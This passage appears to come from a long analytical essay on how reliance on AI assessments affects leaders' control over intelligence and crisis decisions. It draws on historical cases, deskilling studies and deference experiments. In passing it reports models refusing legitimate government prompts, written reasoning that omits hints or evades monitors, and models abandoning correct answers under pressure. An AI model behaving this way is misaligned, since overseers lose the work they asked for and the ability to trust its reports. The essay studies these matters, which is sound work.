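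In an intelligence agency, the same process would begin with junior staff. New analysts learn about a country through tedious work: reading hundreds of reports, discarding most of them, and drafting paragraphs for a senior colleague to critique. A language model does the sifting and drafting in seconds, so junior analysts edit its text and do less of the reading that would have taught them what to look for. Senior analysts also write less and get out of practice. The office still produces as much as before, or more, so whoever controls the budget reasonably asks why it needs so many people, and it fills fewer vacancies. Once the last people who learned the subject without AI retire, nobody left in the office can judge with confidence whether its analysis is good.

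The loss of expertise can stay hidden for years, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a China desk has 40 analysts who can write a sound assessment unaided. Five leave every year, and five juniors used to reach that standard every year. If software takes over the work that trained the juniors, and none of them reaches the standard any more, the desk has 30 such analysts after two years, 20 after four and none after eight. Its weekly output could stay steady throughout. If the desk needs 20 such analysts to cope with a crisis, it fails the withdrawal test from the fifth year, and a government that notices only then must wait years for its next trained analyst. In practice some juniors would still learn, which would slow the decline.

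The problem is worse in intelligence analysis than in running a chemical plant because mistakes are harder to detect. A plant with a faulty controller eventually overheats and sets off an alarm, but a mistaken estimate of whether Beijing wants talks may never be discovered, because the president acts on it and nobody learns what would have happened otherwise.

### Evidence of lost skill

The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. It compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4%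 of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 95% confidence interval for this drop of 6 percentage points ran from about 2 to 10 points.

The decline took only months, even though these doctors were experienced. But they saw different patients before and after AI was adopted, the study had no comparison group of clinics that never adopted it, and a heavier workload could explain part of the drop. The finding is a serious warning, though one study of this kind is not enough to establish how large the effect is.

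In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment in which 52 software engineers, most of them junior, completed a task using a programming library they did not know. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assisted group had not finished the task significantly faster. Within that group, those who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better in the quiz than those who had it write the code. The study came from Anthropic, which had no commercial interest in finding this result, but it covered only one short session and cannot show what happens over a career.

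Neither study tested intelligence analysts, whose knowledge of a foreign leadership builds up over years and may fade more slowly than the visual skill of spotting a growth on a screen. Still, the results match the two human steps in Bainbridge's argument, since experts who relied on a tool performed worse without it and beginners who relied on one learned less. This makes it reasonable to expect some loss of expertise among analysts, though how much and how soon is unknown.

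### Staff cuts and their causes

Intelligence agencies and foreign ministries have lost many people since 2025, but the officials responsible mostly gave reasons other than reliance on AI analysis.

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, announced that she would shrink her office, which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies, by more than 40%. She cited bloat, leaks and the political misuse of intelligence. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that the Trump administration planned to cut about 1,200 CIA posts over several years, partly by hiring fewer people. The State Department dismissed roughly 1,350 staff in July 2025 in a reorganisation meant to remove overlapping offices. Its Bureau of Intelligence and Research has only a few hundred people and is known for judgements that differ from those of the larger agencies, so losing even a few specialists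 there could deprive a president of a second opinion. In Britain, the head of the diplomatic service, Oliver Robbins, told Parliament in 2025 that the Foreign Office would shrink by 15 to 25%, mainly to save money.

AI was spreading through the same institutions. By 2024 thousands of US intelligence analysts were using Osiris, a CIA tool that summarises open sources and answers follow-up questions. The State Department gave its staff a chatbot called StateChat. Gabbard said AI had sped up the search for sensitive material in files on President Kennedy's assassination. In late 2024 the British government tested Microsoft's Copilot with 20,000 officials, who estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day.

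The cuts and the software arrived together, but this does not show that one caused the other. Evidence that AI was responsible would be an agency abolishing the posts whose work its software had taken over, and citing the software's output when it did so. The reasons in the public record for the cuts at these four institutions are instead politics, reorganisation and budgets. The budget step of the argument therefore remains a plausible forecast.

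But the reason for a cut makes little difference to the withdrawal test. An office that loses a third of its analysts for political reasons and then uses AI to keep up its output depends on AI as much as one that dismissed them because of the software. Hiring freezes are especially damaging because they cut off the supply of junior analysts. Hegseth's policy of tying budgets to AI use also pushes offices toward dependence on AI.

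Governments can lose their fallback tools as well as their experts. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the US military once used to analyse data, its AI chief said in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Using one system surely saves money and spares officers from copying figures between screens. But if Maven fails, the military may have no older program to go back to.

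### What governments gain

Defenders of AI adoption reply that the lost work was never the valuable part of the job. An analyst who no longer spends the morning sorting cables can question sources, look for evidence against the favoured view, or talk to diplomats who have met the people concerned. Defenders also argue that sorting cables was a slow and wasteful way to train analysts, and that agencies can teach judgement directly.

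This could well be right for analysts who already know their subject. In the programming experiment, people who used the assistant to understand the task learned more than those who used it to avoid the task, which offers some support. An agency could build on that by having juniors write their own assessment before they see the software's. But the time saved has to go into harder analysis, and an agency that treats it as a way to save money will cut posts instead. Frequent practice without AI also reduces output, so a manager whose budget depends on usage figures has little reason to provide it.

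The reply is strongest for small states. A small state's foreign ministry might have three officials for the whole of East Asia, none of whom reads Chinese. Before AI, it relied on newspapers and whatever larger allies chose to share. With AI, it can read Chinese official statements every morning, compare them with ten years of earlier ones and question an ally's claim. If the software fails, the ministry returns to its earlier position without having lost any skill, because its officials could not do this work before. The ministry is better off even if the analysis is indispensable by the definition above.

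Its leader, who once had to accept an ally's account almost in full, may also gain real authority. The three officials can't judge the software's reading of a Chinese text any better than they could judge the ally's, but they can now compare the two accounts, which is an improvement. They can also hire a fourth official who reads Chinese. Dependence would become dangerous if the ministry took on commitments it could manage only with the software, such as mediating a dispute whose details nobody on its staff understands.

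### Who gains the control a leader loses

When a leader can no longer judge AI analysis or do without it, someone else gains more say over what the government does. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was largely about whether the developer had gained that say. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon accused Anthropic of inserting itself into the chain of command. A lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, which backed the government in court, argued that no company should become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

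The facts in the case suggest that Anthropic had a weaker kind of power than a veto, since it could not have stopped an operation in progress. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company had no back door into the Pentagon's systems, could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, and could enforce its two restrictions only by contract. A safeguard in the Pentagon's version scored the risk of each prompt, but it could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

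A developer has more influence over the next version of its model. The appeals court noted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new model, and that the Pentagon cannot use systems that "remain trapped in amber", in an opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that over-restricted models might shut down unexpectedly and ruin an operation. A mild precedent came in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US public health agency, the CDC, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Unlike a refusal, a change in how a new model assesses threats could go unnoticed, especially under Hegseth's 30-day target for adopting new models.

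A government's executive branch can discipline an AI developer, though this takes months. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over his department, and he then removed the company from its supply chain. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same treatment. The government has a harder problem in its case against all AI suppliers, because it conceded in the California court that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model.

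The company that connects the models to the data may be in a stronger position than the company that trains them. Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business, while Palantir kept it. Palantir's platform lets users switch between models, which Sankar says drives its commercial growth. Each switch makes the models easier to replace and the platform harder to replace. Whoever sets up the platform also decides which databases a model can search, how it ranks the results and what an officer sees first. Neither the model's developer nor the president has a part in most of these choices.

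Inside the government, control passes to the agency that runs the system and, within it, to the few people who understand it well. During the replacement, one official decided which units could keep Claude. The heaviest users, who had built their own workflows around the model, knew when to doubt it, and a senior adviser with a question about an assessment would have had to ask them. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, these users are the informed party. They may not want to influence a war, but the president's circle will often have to take their word for what the system can do.

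Which of these groups matters most depends on the length of the crisis. Over several years, the developer's training choices and the agency's hiring matter a great deal, and a president can change both. In the week of the blockade, the model and its training are fixed. If the president distrusts an assessment and asks for one from a different model, the same technical staff will probably handle the request, using the same platform and data.

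## Whether AI opacity differs from leaders' old dependence on intelligence they could not verify

A president who cannot check an AI assessment is in much the same position as earlier leaders, who nearly always acted on claims they could not verify themselves, made by specialists whose methods they did not understand. Some of those claims were false. Historians still write that Kennedy decided what to do about Cuba, and by this argument they could write the same of a president who relies on a language model.

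An assessment is opaque when its user cannot trace or judge the reasoning behind it. Opacity depends on the user as well as the assessment, since a rocket engineer can follow a memo on fuel trailers that a minister cannot. Three American cases show how much opacity presidents have faced and what they could do about it.

### Cuba, October 1962

On 16 October 1962, Arthur Lundahl, the CIA's chief interpreter of photographs, briefed President Kennedy on pictures that a U-2 spy plane had taken two days earlier. According to the CIA transcript (1962), he pointed out a medium-range missile launch site and at least fourteen canvas-covered trailers, each 67 feet long. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, wrote in his memoir *Thirteen Days* that he "had to take their word for it", as the site looked to him like a farmer's clearing or the basement of a house.

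The analysts were more cautious in writing. They said in their first memorandum, which Alpha History reproduces, that two areas "appear to contain" Soviet missiles. General Marshall Carter, the CIA's deputy director, recalled in *Memorandum for the record by General Carter, October 17* briefing the group on "what we thought we saw".

Kennedy could not interpret the photographs himself, but he could question the people who did. Sidney Graybeal, the missile expert in the room, told WGBH that Kennedy first asked how soon the missiles could fire. Graybeal thought it just as important to tell a president what the experts did not know. The State Department's *Memorandum for the record, October 16* (1962) shows that they told Kennedy a working missile needed a hard, stable platform and that the photographs could not confirm there was one.

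That evening McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, asked how anyone really knew what these missiles were and how far they could fly. Carter replied that the analysts and a committee of missile experts, which had met all afternoon, judged that the missiles' visible features matched known Soviet types. Bundy said the figures had been in charts for years, but he did not know how the agencies knew them. Carter mentioned test firings and secret sources, and said he would have to bring in the analysts for the full account. One of those sources was Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West. Analysts drew on his material for many of the missile evaluations in the CIA's *Cuban Missile Crisis 1962*, a volume of declassified documents.

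Kennedy also ordered more surveillance as soon as the first report arrived, he said in his televised address of 22 October (Kennedy, 1962, *JFK speech Oct 22 1962*). Two days before the address, he and his advisers spent twenty minutes on the photographs and on a report by three expert bodies, according to *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (JFK: The Last Speech, 2026).

Kennedy could not check some facts at all. Historians learned decades later that the Soviet Union had about 42,000 troops in Cuba, several times the American estimate, and that they had short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. If Kennedy had ordered the invasion some of his advisers favoured, he would have done so without knowing this.

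### Iraq, 2002

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. A presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraqi weapons.

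The claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories rested mainly on an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball. German intelligence passed on about a hundred reports from him but would not let American officers question him. The commission found that only one American official had met him before the war. Analysts believed other sources backed him up, although the Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled one of them a fabricator. The CIA interviewed Curveball in 2004 and decided he had made up his story. In 2011 he told *The Guardian* that he had lied.

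President Bush could read a dissent on the nuclear question because the State Department's small intelligence bureau had put its objections in the estimate. The estimate contained no such warning about the mobile laboratories and did not disclose how little Washington knew about the source. Asking questions did not help Bush much either. In *Plan of Attack*, the journalist Bob Woodward describes a meeting in December 2002 at which Bush doubted the strength of the evidence and George Tenet, the CIA's director, called the case a "slam dunk". Tenet later said he had meant the case the government could make in public, but either way, Bush had asked for evidence and got Tenet's assurance instead.

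### The bin Laden raid, 2011

In spring 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Overhead cameras had filmed a man pacing in the yard, but never clearly enough to identify him. President Obama later said in a television interview that some officials had put the chance that bin Laden was there at 30 or 40% and others at 80 or 90%. Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, said 60%. By his own account, Morell also told Obama that the circumstantial case for Iraqi weapons had been stronger than this one.

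These officials had largely the same evidence. When Obama asked why their numbers differed so much, Morell answered that officers who had spent years successfully hunting al-Qaeda were more confident than those who remembered Iraq. Obama could not have learned this about his advisers from the numbers alone. A separate team of analysts also reviewed the case and was more doubtful than the CIA's own analysts. Obama concluded that the odds were about even, according to Mark Bowden's book *The Finish*.

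Obama could not send someone to the door to check the estimate, because bin Laden might have fled, but he could choose an action that depended less on it. Bombing the compound might have left nobody sure who had died, whereas soldiers on the ground could identify the body. Choosing such an action is an underrated way for a leader to keep control when the evidence is opaque, and it would work equally well with an AI assessment.

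None of the three presidents verified the central claim himself, so it would be unreasonable to demand that a president who uses AI do so. Kennedy's advisers, however, could take a question to someone who had measured the trailers or studied the test firings. In the Iraq case, the claim came from a man whom the Americans could not interview. Leaders have long relied on claims they could not verify themselves, and this is often tolerable. It becomes much more dangerous when nobody the leader can reach can check the reasoning either.

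### Careers and sources

The risk of losing a career over a bad call is a weaker reason than many people think to trust a human analyst over a model. That risk also discourages analysts from contradicting a director or delivering news that a president does not want. Punishment does not reliably follow failure either. Tenet resigned in 2004 and received the Presidential Medal of Freedom that December. And although a model has no career to lose, people behind an AI report still have something at stake, including the analyst who signs it and the company that wants its contract renewed.

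Knowing an adviser for a long time matters more, because a president can learn to adjust for the adviser's habit of exaggerating or hedging. Hegseth's 30-day target encourages frequent changes of model, which make it harder to learn a model's habits in the same way.

Partly because of Iraq, Congress called for analytic standards in its 2004 intelligence reform. The resulting rules, Intelligence Community Directive 203, require analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgements, and consider alternatives. They also define "likely" as a chance of 55 to 80% and "very likely" as 80 to 95%. Under these rules, the 2002 estimate should have told Bush that its claim about mobile laboratories depended mainly on one man whom American officers had not questioned.

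An AI system that retrieves documents can help with this work by searching far more reports than an analyst has time to read and listing its sources beside each sentence. A reader still has to open each source and check whether it supports the sentence. Much of what a language model contributes also comes from training, which leaves no document to check. For example, if a system puts the chance that Beijing wants talks at 70%, it may cite three speeches by Chinese officials, but no document explains why those speeches justify 70% rather than 40%.

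A country specialist's instinct has the same gap, as the range of numbers in the bin Laden case shows. ICD 203 addresses it by requiring the specialist to label the figure as a judgement. An agency could apply the same rule to AI by having a person trace every factual claim to a report and mark the rest as the system's inference. This would take away some of the speed that made the system attractive.

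### When the copies agree

Obama learned something from his advisers' disagreement, but a government that asks ten copies of one model the same question may learn much less from their agreement.

Suppose three analysts answer a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right in 51.2% of cases (0.8³) and all three are wrong in 0.8% (0.2³). They disagree in the remaining 48%, which gives the reader a reason to look again. When they agree, they are wrong only about 1.5% of the time (0.8 divided by 52). Three copies that always give the same answer are each just as accurate, but their unanimous answer is wrong 20% of the time. A president who treats it as three independent opinions would underestimate the risk of error about thirteenfold.

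Real cases fall between these extremes. A model's answers vary somewhat from run to run, so repeating a question can expose a shaky answer, but not a mistake that training has built into every copy. Using models from different companies helps, though less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

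Human analysts also make correlated errors. In 2002, most US intelligence agencies and several foreign services believed Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, because they shared sources and assumed that Saddam Hussein was hiding something. Human institutions sometimes include an office that works differently, such as the State Department bureau that dissented from the judgment that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. A government could try to build similar variety into its AI systems by giving them different documents and instructions. But if all its departments buy the same two or three models, it may have less variety than US intelligence had in 2002, while appearing to have more opinions.

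### Stated reasons and actual causes

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this does not necessarily solve the problem of opacity. Researchers call such reasoning *faithful* if it reflects the process that actually produced the answer. Reasoning can be convincing without being faithful, just as a manager who has already chosen a friend for a job can still write a fine account of the friend's qualifications.

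In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once plainly and once with a hint at a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the switch, so a faithful explanation should have mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both mentioned it less often on harder questions.

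A more encouraging 2025 study by Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested models on tasks too difficult to solve without written reasoning. The models could hide what they were doing from a monitor only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies that people had written for them. The two findings are consistent because a model can use a hint in one unwritten step, however hard the question is, but cannot easily carry out a long calculation without leaving traces. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence that a model did a complicated piece of work than that it wasn't swayed by something simple, such as a hint.

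Simple influences on an AI system's analysis are common in a crisis. A planner in the Taiwan case might ask for a ranking of options and mention in passing that the defence secretary likes naval escorts. The system might then rank escorts first and supply four pages on shipping law and Chinese naval strength. Even if every sentence is true, the president has no way to see that the secretary's preference produced the ranking.

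People also give reasons for their judgements that leave out what influenced them. In an experiment published in 1977 by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When asked why, they cited qualities such as the knit, and nobody mentioned position. People's explanations of their own judgements are therefore a weak standard to hold AI to.

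Leaders also do not always need to know the true cause of a recommendation. If the evidence is real and the argument sound, a president can accept the argument on its merits, whatever led the system to write it. Bundy asked what the evidence was, not what had gone through an analyst's mind. The cause matters when an argument depends on judgement that the reader cannot repeat, such as the 70% figure, or when the system has left out evidence on the other side. The reader is then also relying on the adviser's disposition, and an unfaithful explanation hides what the reader most needs to know.

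### Where a machine is easier to check

An investigator who suspects that the secretary's preference affected the ranking can delete the sentence stating it and run the system repeatedly. If sanctions now come first in most runs, the preference mattered. Nobody can do this with a human planner, who remembers the first answer and the secretary's opinion. The test doesn't rely on the model's explanations, so it works even if they are unfaithful.

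Agencies can also test an AI system on thousands of past cases. If it makes no errors in *n* independent tests, they can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. For three thousand tests, that limit is about 0.1%, and no analyst could complete that many in a lifetime. For a task such as finding ships in satellite images, such a record could justify more trust than most human experts have earned.

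Confrontations between nuclear powers are much rarer. Even thirty tests without an error, a generous count of comparable crises, would show only that the error rate is below about 10%. The most famous cases also make poor tests, because a model trained on histories of the Cuban crisis can repeat the outcome without predicting it. Developers can avoid this by testing on events that happened after training, but that leaves even fewer cases. The error estimate also assumes that the next crisis will resemble past ones, and an adversary who knows about the system has good reason to make it different.

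A leader can question an AI for as long as they like, but its answers deserve some caution because models can back down when challenged. Anthropic researchers found in 2023 that assistants often abandoned a correct answer when a user merely asked whether they were sure. Newer models may do this less. But a senior official learns little by pressing either an AI or a junior analyst until they agree.

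All these checks require someone with access, skill and time, and most have to happen before the crisis. A president with one evening to decide cannot commission three thousand tests, but can ask whether anybody ran them, on what kind of case and with which version of the model.

### A double standard?

Philosophers disagree about whether it is fair to ask more openness of machines than of people. In 2019 John Zerilli and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics often hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard. Judges and officials explain their decisions by citing beliefs and aims, and nobody expects them to describe what their neurons were doing. Zerilli and his colleagues thought that algorithms should offer roughly the same kind of explanation.

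Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, that some situations call for a higher standard for algorithms. The evidence on faithfulness supports their view. People are unreliable at explaining their own reasoning, but a leader has a lifetime's experience of how people go wrong, through ambition, loyalty, fatigue or a bad experience in Iraq. Morell could explain his colleagues' numbers in one sentence, and Obama could understand him at once. Nobody yet has comparable experience of how a language model goes wrong. A model may answer a hard legal question well and then misread a cargo list, which a human expert rarely does, so its good answers are a less reliable guide to whether its next one will be right.

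Alex John London, a philosopher who works on medical ethics, argues for caring less about explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and he thinks they can reasonably prefer an accurate opaque system to a less accurate one that they understand. His argument is persuasive where careful trials exist, as with a well-tested ship detector. It gives much less support to trusting an estimate of whether Beijing will fight, because there are no such trials to make up for not understanding how the system reached its estimate.

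A higher standard is therefore justified for some tasks but hard to defend for others. The fewer comparable cases there are, the more a leader needs an argument that someone can examine. This applies to human advisers too, though a government usually has more ways to examine them.

### The Chinese ship

The false report about a Chinese ship, which Lillis and Cohen revealed for CNN, is the best public test of these arguments so far. The incident took place in the Middle East during the war with Iran. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn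 the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated in the military.

Commanders prepared to intercept the ship, with armed personnel getting ready to board and military aircraft in the air. According to CNN, as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials looked more closely at the report just before the operation and found that AI had helped generate it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The military then called off the boarding.

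Two things were opaque here. The first was how the chatbot got from a cargo list to nuclear components, which the analyst either could not follow or did not try to. The second was the use of AI itself. Commanders saw a report that The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes as "formatted like any other" and, by all appearances, took it for ordinary analysis. A reader who does not know that a chatbot identified the cargo has no reason to question the report as they would a chatbot's answer.

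A line saying "a chatbot inferred this from the manifest and no analyst has confirmed it" would have dealt with much of the second problem, which has little to do with the inner workings of language models. A report that met the standards of ICD 203 would have needed something similar. Schuler adds that the military and the intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI output. The Pentagon office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI might press for one, but it had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

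This case could support the view that nothing has changed. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, says there were always bad intelligence officers who never asked where their data came from. The remedy was also old. Officials went back to the underlying intelligence, as Bundy had wanted to do in 1962, and did not need to know how the chatbot worked. This error was in one respect easier to catch than Curveball's, because the Americans apparently already had the material they needed, whereas Curveball was in Germany and his story survived for about four years.

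Schneider also thinks AI makes things worse, because "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment" while the origin of the data becomes harder to see. The incident supports her view. Curveball's story needed a determined liar, a foreign intelligence service and years of reports before it reached a president, while this error apparently needed only one analyst, one question and some formatting. If false reports become that easy to produce, officials will have to check many more of them in the same amount of time.

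The case's value as evidence depends on what CNN's four anonymous sources knew. Two of them described the preparations to board, and the claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. Schuler reports that the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. US Central Command had not immediately responded to a request either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The sources may have wanted to slow the Pentagon's adoption of AI, or to blame software for an analyst's carelessness. Their four compatible accounts make it likely that something close to this happened, but they don't settle the details.

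The accounts do not identify the ship's cargo. If it was ordinary machinery that could also serve a nuclear programme, the chatbot misjudged an ambiguous item, as a tired analyst might. If nothing in the intelligence pointed to nuclear components, the chatbot made them up. The Maritime Executive treats the error as an invention, but Keating notes that CNN's report does not establish exactly how the analyst used AI to reach the conclusion. The accounts also omit how high the plan had gone, so it is unclear whether a president would have had the chance to stop it.

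It is also unclear why officials looked again. A rule may have required them to review the sources before any boarding, in which case the safeguard worked, though very late. Or someone may have found the claim odd. The Maritime Executive reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before. The number of those errors the military caught before acting on them is not public.

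## How far people defer to AI judgements

The commanders who prepared to board the Chinese ship were following a chatbot's conclusion, apparently without knowing it. Most people who consult AI know they are doing so and are free to disagree with it, and researchers have begun to measure how often they disagree. The subjects of these studies are mostly cadets, data analysts and members of the public, so the results apply better to a president's staff than to a president.

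### Four ways of agreeing

Deference means adopting an adviser's judgement because the adviser gave it, without settling the question oneself. Suppose a defence minister in the Taiwan case reads that the AI system ranks naval escorts above sanctions, and agrees. An observer could not tell from that agreement alone whether the minister had deferred to the system or settled the question independently.

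Deferring to the system's ranking is reasonable if the minister knows that the system has been right about such questions more often than the ministry's own planners. A minister who defers for this reason would stop if the system's record got worse.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily and to miss errors it does not flag. A minister with this bias trusts the ranking more than its record warrants, and may not open a navy report that contradicts it. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm.

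A minister can also accept the AI's ranking to save effort, as in the model from *When Thinking Pays Off*. The minister doubts the ranking but decides that checking it is not worth a night's work.

Persuasion is different from all of these because a persuaded minister has decided the question, as the president did when weighing the ambassador's cable. The same argument for escorts would have convinced the minister if an admiral had made it.

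An experimenter could separate the four motives by changing one thing at a time: the system's record, the contrary evidence, the time and effort needed to check, or the name on the argument. That experiment can't be run on a minister during a blockade. The motives also mix, since a well-written argument often makes further checking seem unnecessary.

People also make the opposite error of rejecting good machine advice, which researchers call *algorithm aversion*. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

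### The West Point experiment

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin studied whether soldiers are more prone to automation bias than civilians. In May 2025 they gave 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point an aircraft identification task. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether a plane was friendly or hostile. In most rounds a teammate then offered an identification, and the cadet could keep or change the first answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still in testing, and whether it was right.

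They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. This group were all aged 25 or under, had some university education, and came from a sample of 9,000 adults that Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had used in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* to study how knowledge of AI affects trust in it. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, people with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most.

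On the easier rounds, where participants could check the plane against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI identification in 3.9% of the rounds with AI advice and the public in 9.0%. Those rounds include ones where the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, Kahn and colleagues found rates of 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for age, sex, knowledge of AI and skill at the task.

The cadets also sensibly relied more on well-tested teammates, changing 8.5% of their answers after hearing from one, compared with 4.6% after hearing from one still in testing. Whether the teammate was a machine or a person made almost no difference. The young civilians barely reacted to the testing label. A presidential adviser reading an AI assessment ought to behave like the cadets, provided the AI's testing status is honestly labelled.

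The reason the cadets did better is less clear, and Kahn and colleagues leave it open. Their training may have helped, but the cadets also differed from the comparison group in nationality, had volunteered for the army, and took the test more than two years after ChatGPT's release. Once the analysis controlled for cadet status, knowing more about AI did not predict fewer errors, which does not fit well with the curve in the earlier study.

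The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, in 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for the public. That result is probably unreliable, because the paper counts a rejection whenever the AI was right and the participant did not switch, which seems to include people who had been right from the start. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 rounds in total. The analysis covers 516, so it almost certainly includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who identified the plane correctly, received the same answer from the algorithm and kept it would then count as averse to algorithms. The figures for wrong advice are much less affected, since a participant had to change an answer to be counted.

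### The analysts and the coin flip

Whether a plane is friendly or hostile is a matter of fact, but many questions in a crisis have no answer that anyone can look up, such as which reports deserve most weight or what would count as success. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested deference on questions of this type in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*. Anthropic, which makes the AI they used, published the trial in October 2026.

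*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes a study of 50 professionals in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect a policy had. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, studying a fictional cooperative's advisory service for farms, and then recommended expanding the service or closing it. The analysis required four choices, and a competent analyst could defend either option in each. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and another was whether to count every farm equally or give big producers more weight.

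For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and to give way if the data clearly favoured the other option. The analysts did not know about the instructions, and none guessed, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial.

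On the four analytical choices, they picked the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The *effect of the lean* is how far decisions shift when an adviser's preferred option is changed at random and the evidence stays the same. If about 86% choose an option when the agent favours it and about 14% choose it when the agent favours the alternative, the effect is 72 percentage points.

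Even among analysts who had already taken a side, 60% switched when the agent disagreed, 53 points more than when it agreed. But KIberblick reports that on 39% of the choices, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

When asked to justify their choices in writing, 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. About half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

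The agent's lean had a 17-point effect on the final recommendation, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). With only 50 participants, the result is compatible with either no direct effect or a fairly large one. In a more troubling exploratory analysis, the four earlier leans alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. An analyst could decide independently whether to close the service and still rely on a number largely determined by four coin flips. President Costa was in a similar position when choosing freely from a list that the system had already shortened.

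Both options were reasonable, so the analysts made no error by following the agent, and "automation bias" is the wrong term for most of what happened here. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or merely went along. The difference matters less for control than one would expect. If an honest case for either option would have convinced the same analyst, the coin still determined the choice, even though the analyst was persuaded. Real authority over such a choice requires hearing the case for the other option, but the agent seldom explained why a competent colleague might prefer it.

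The agent also made the analysts' work much better. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial, says that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. A minister shown those figures would adopt the agent, and the improvement in quality would justify that decision.

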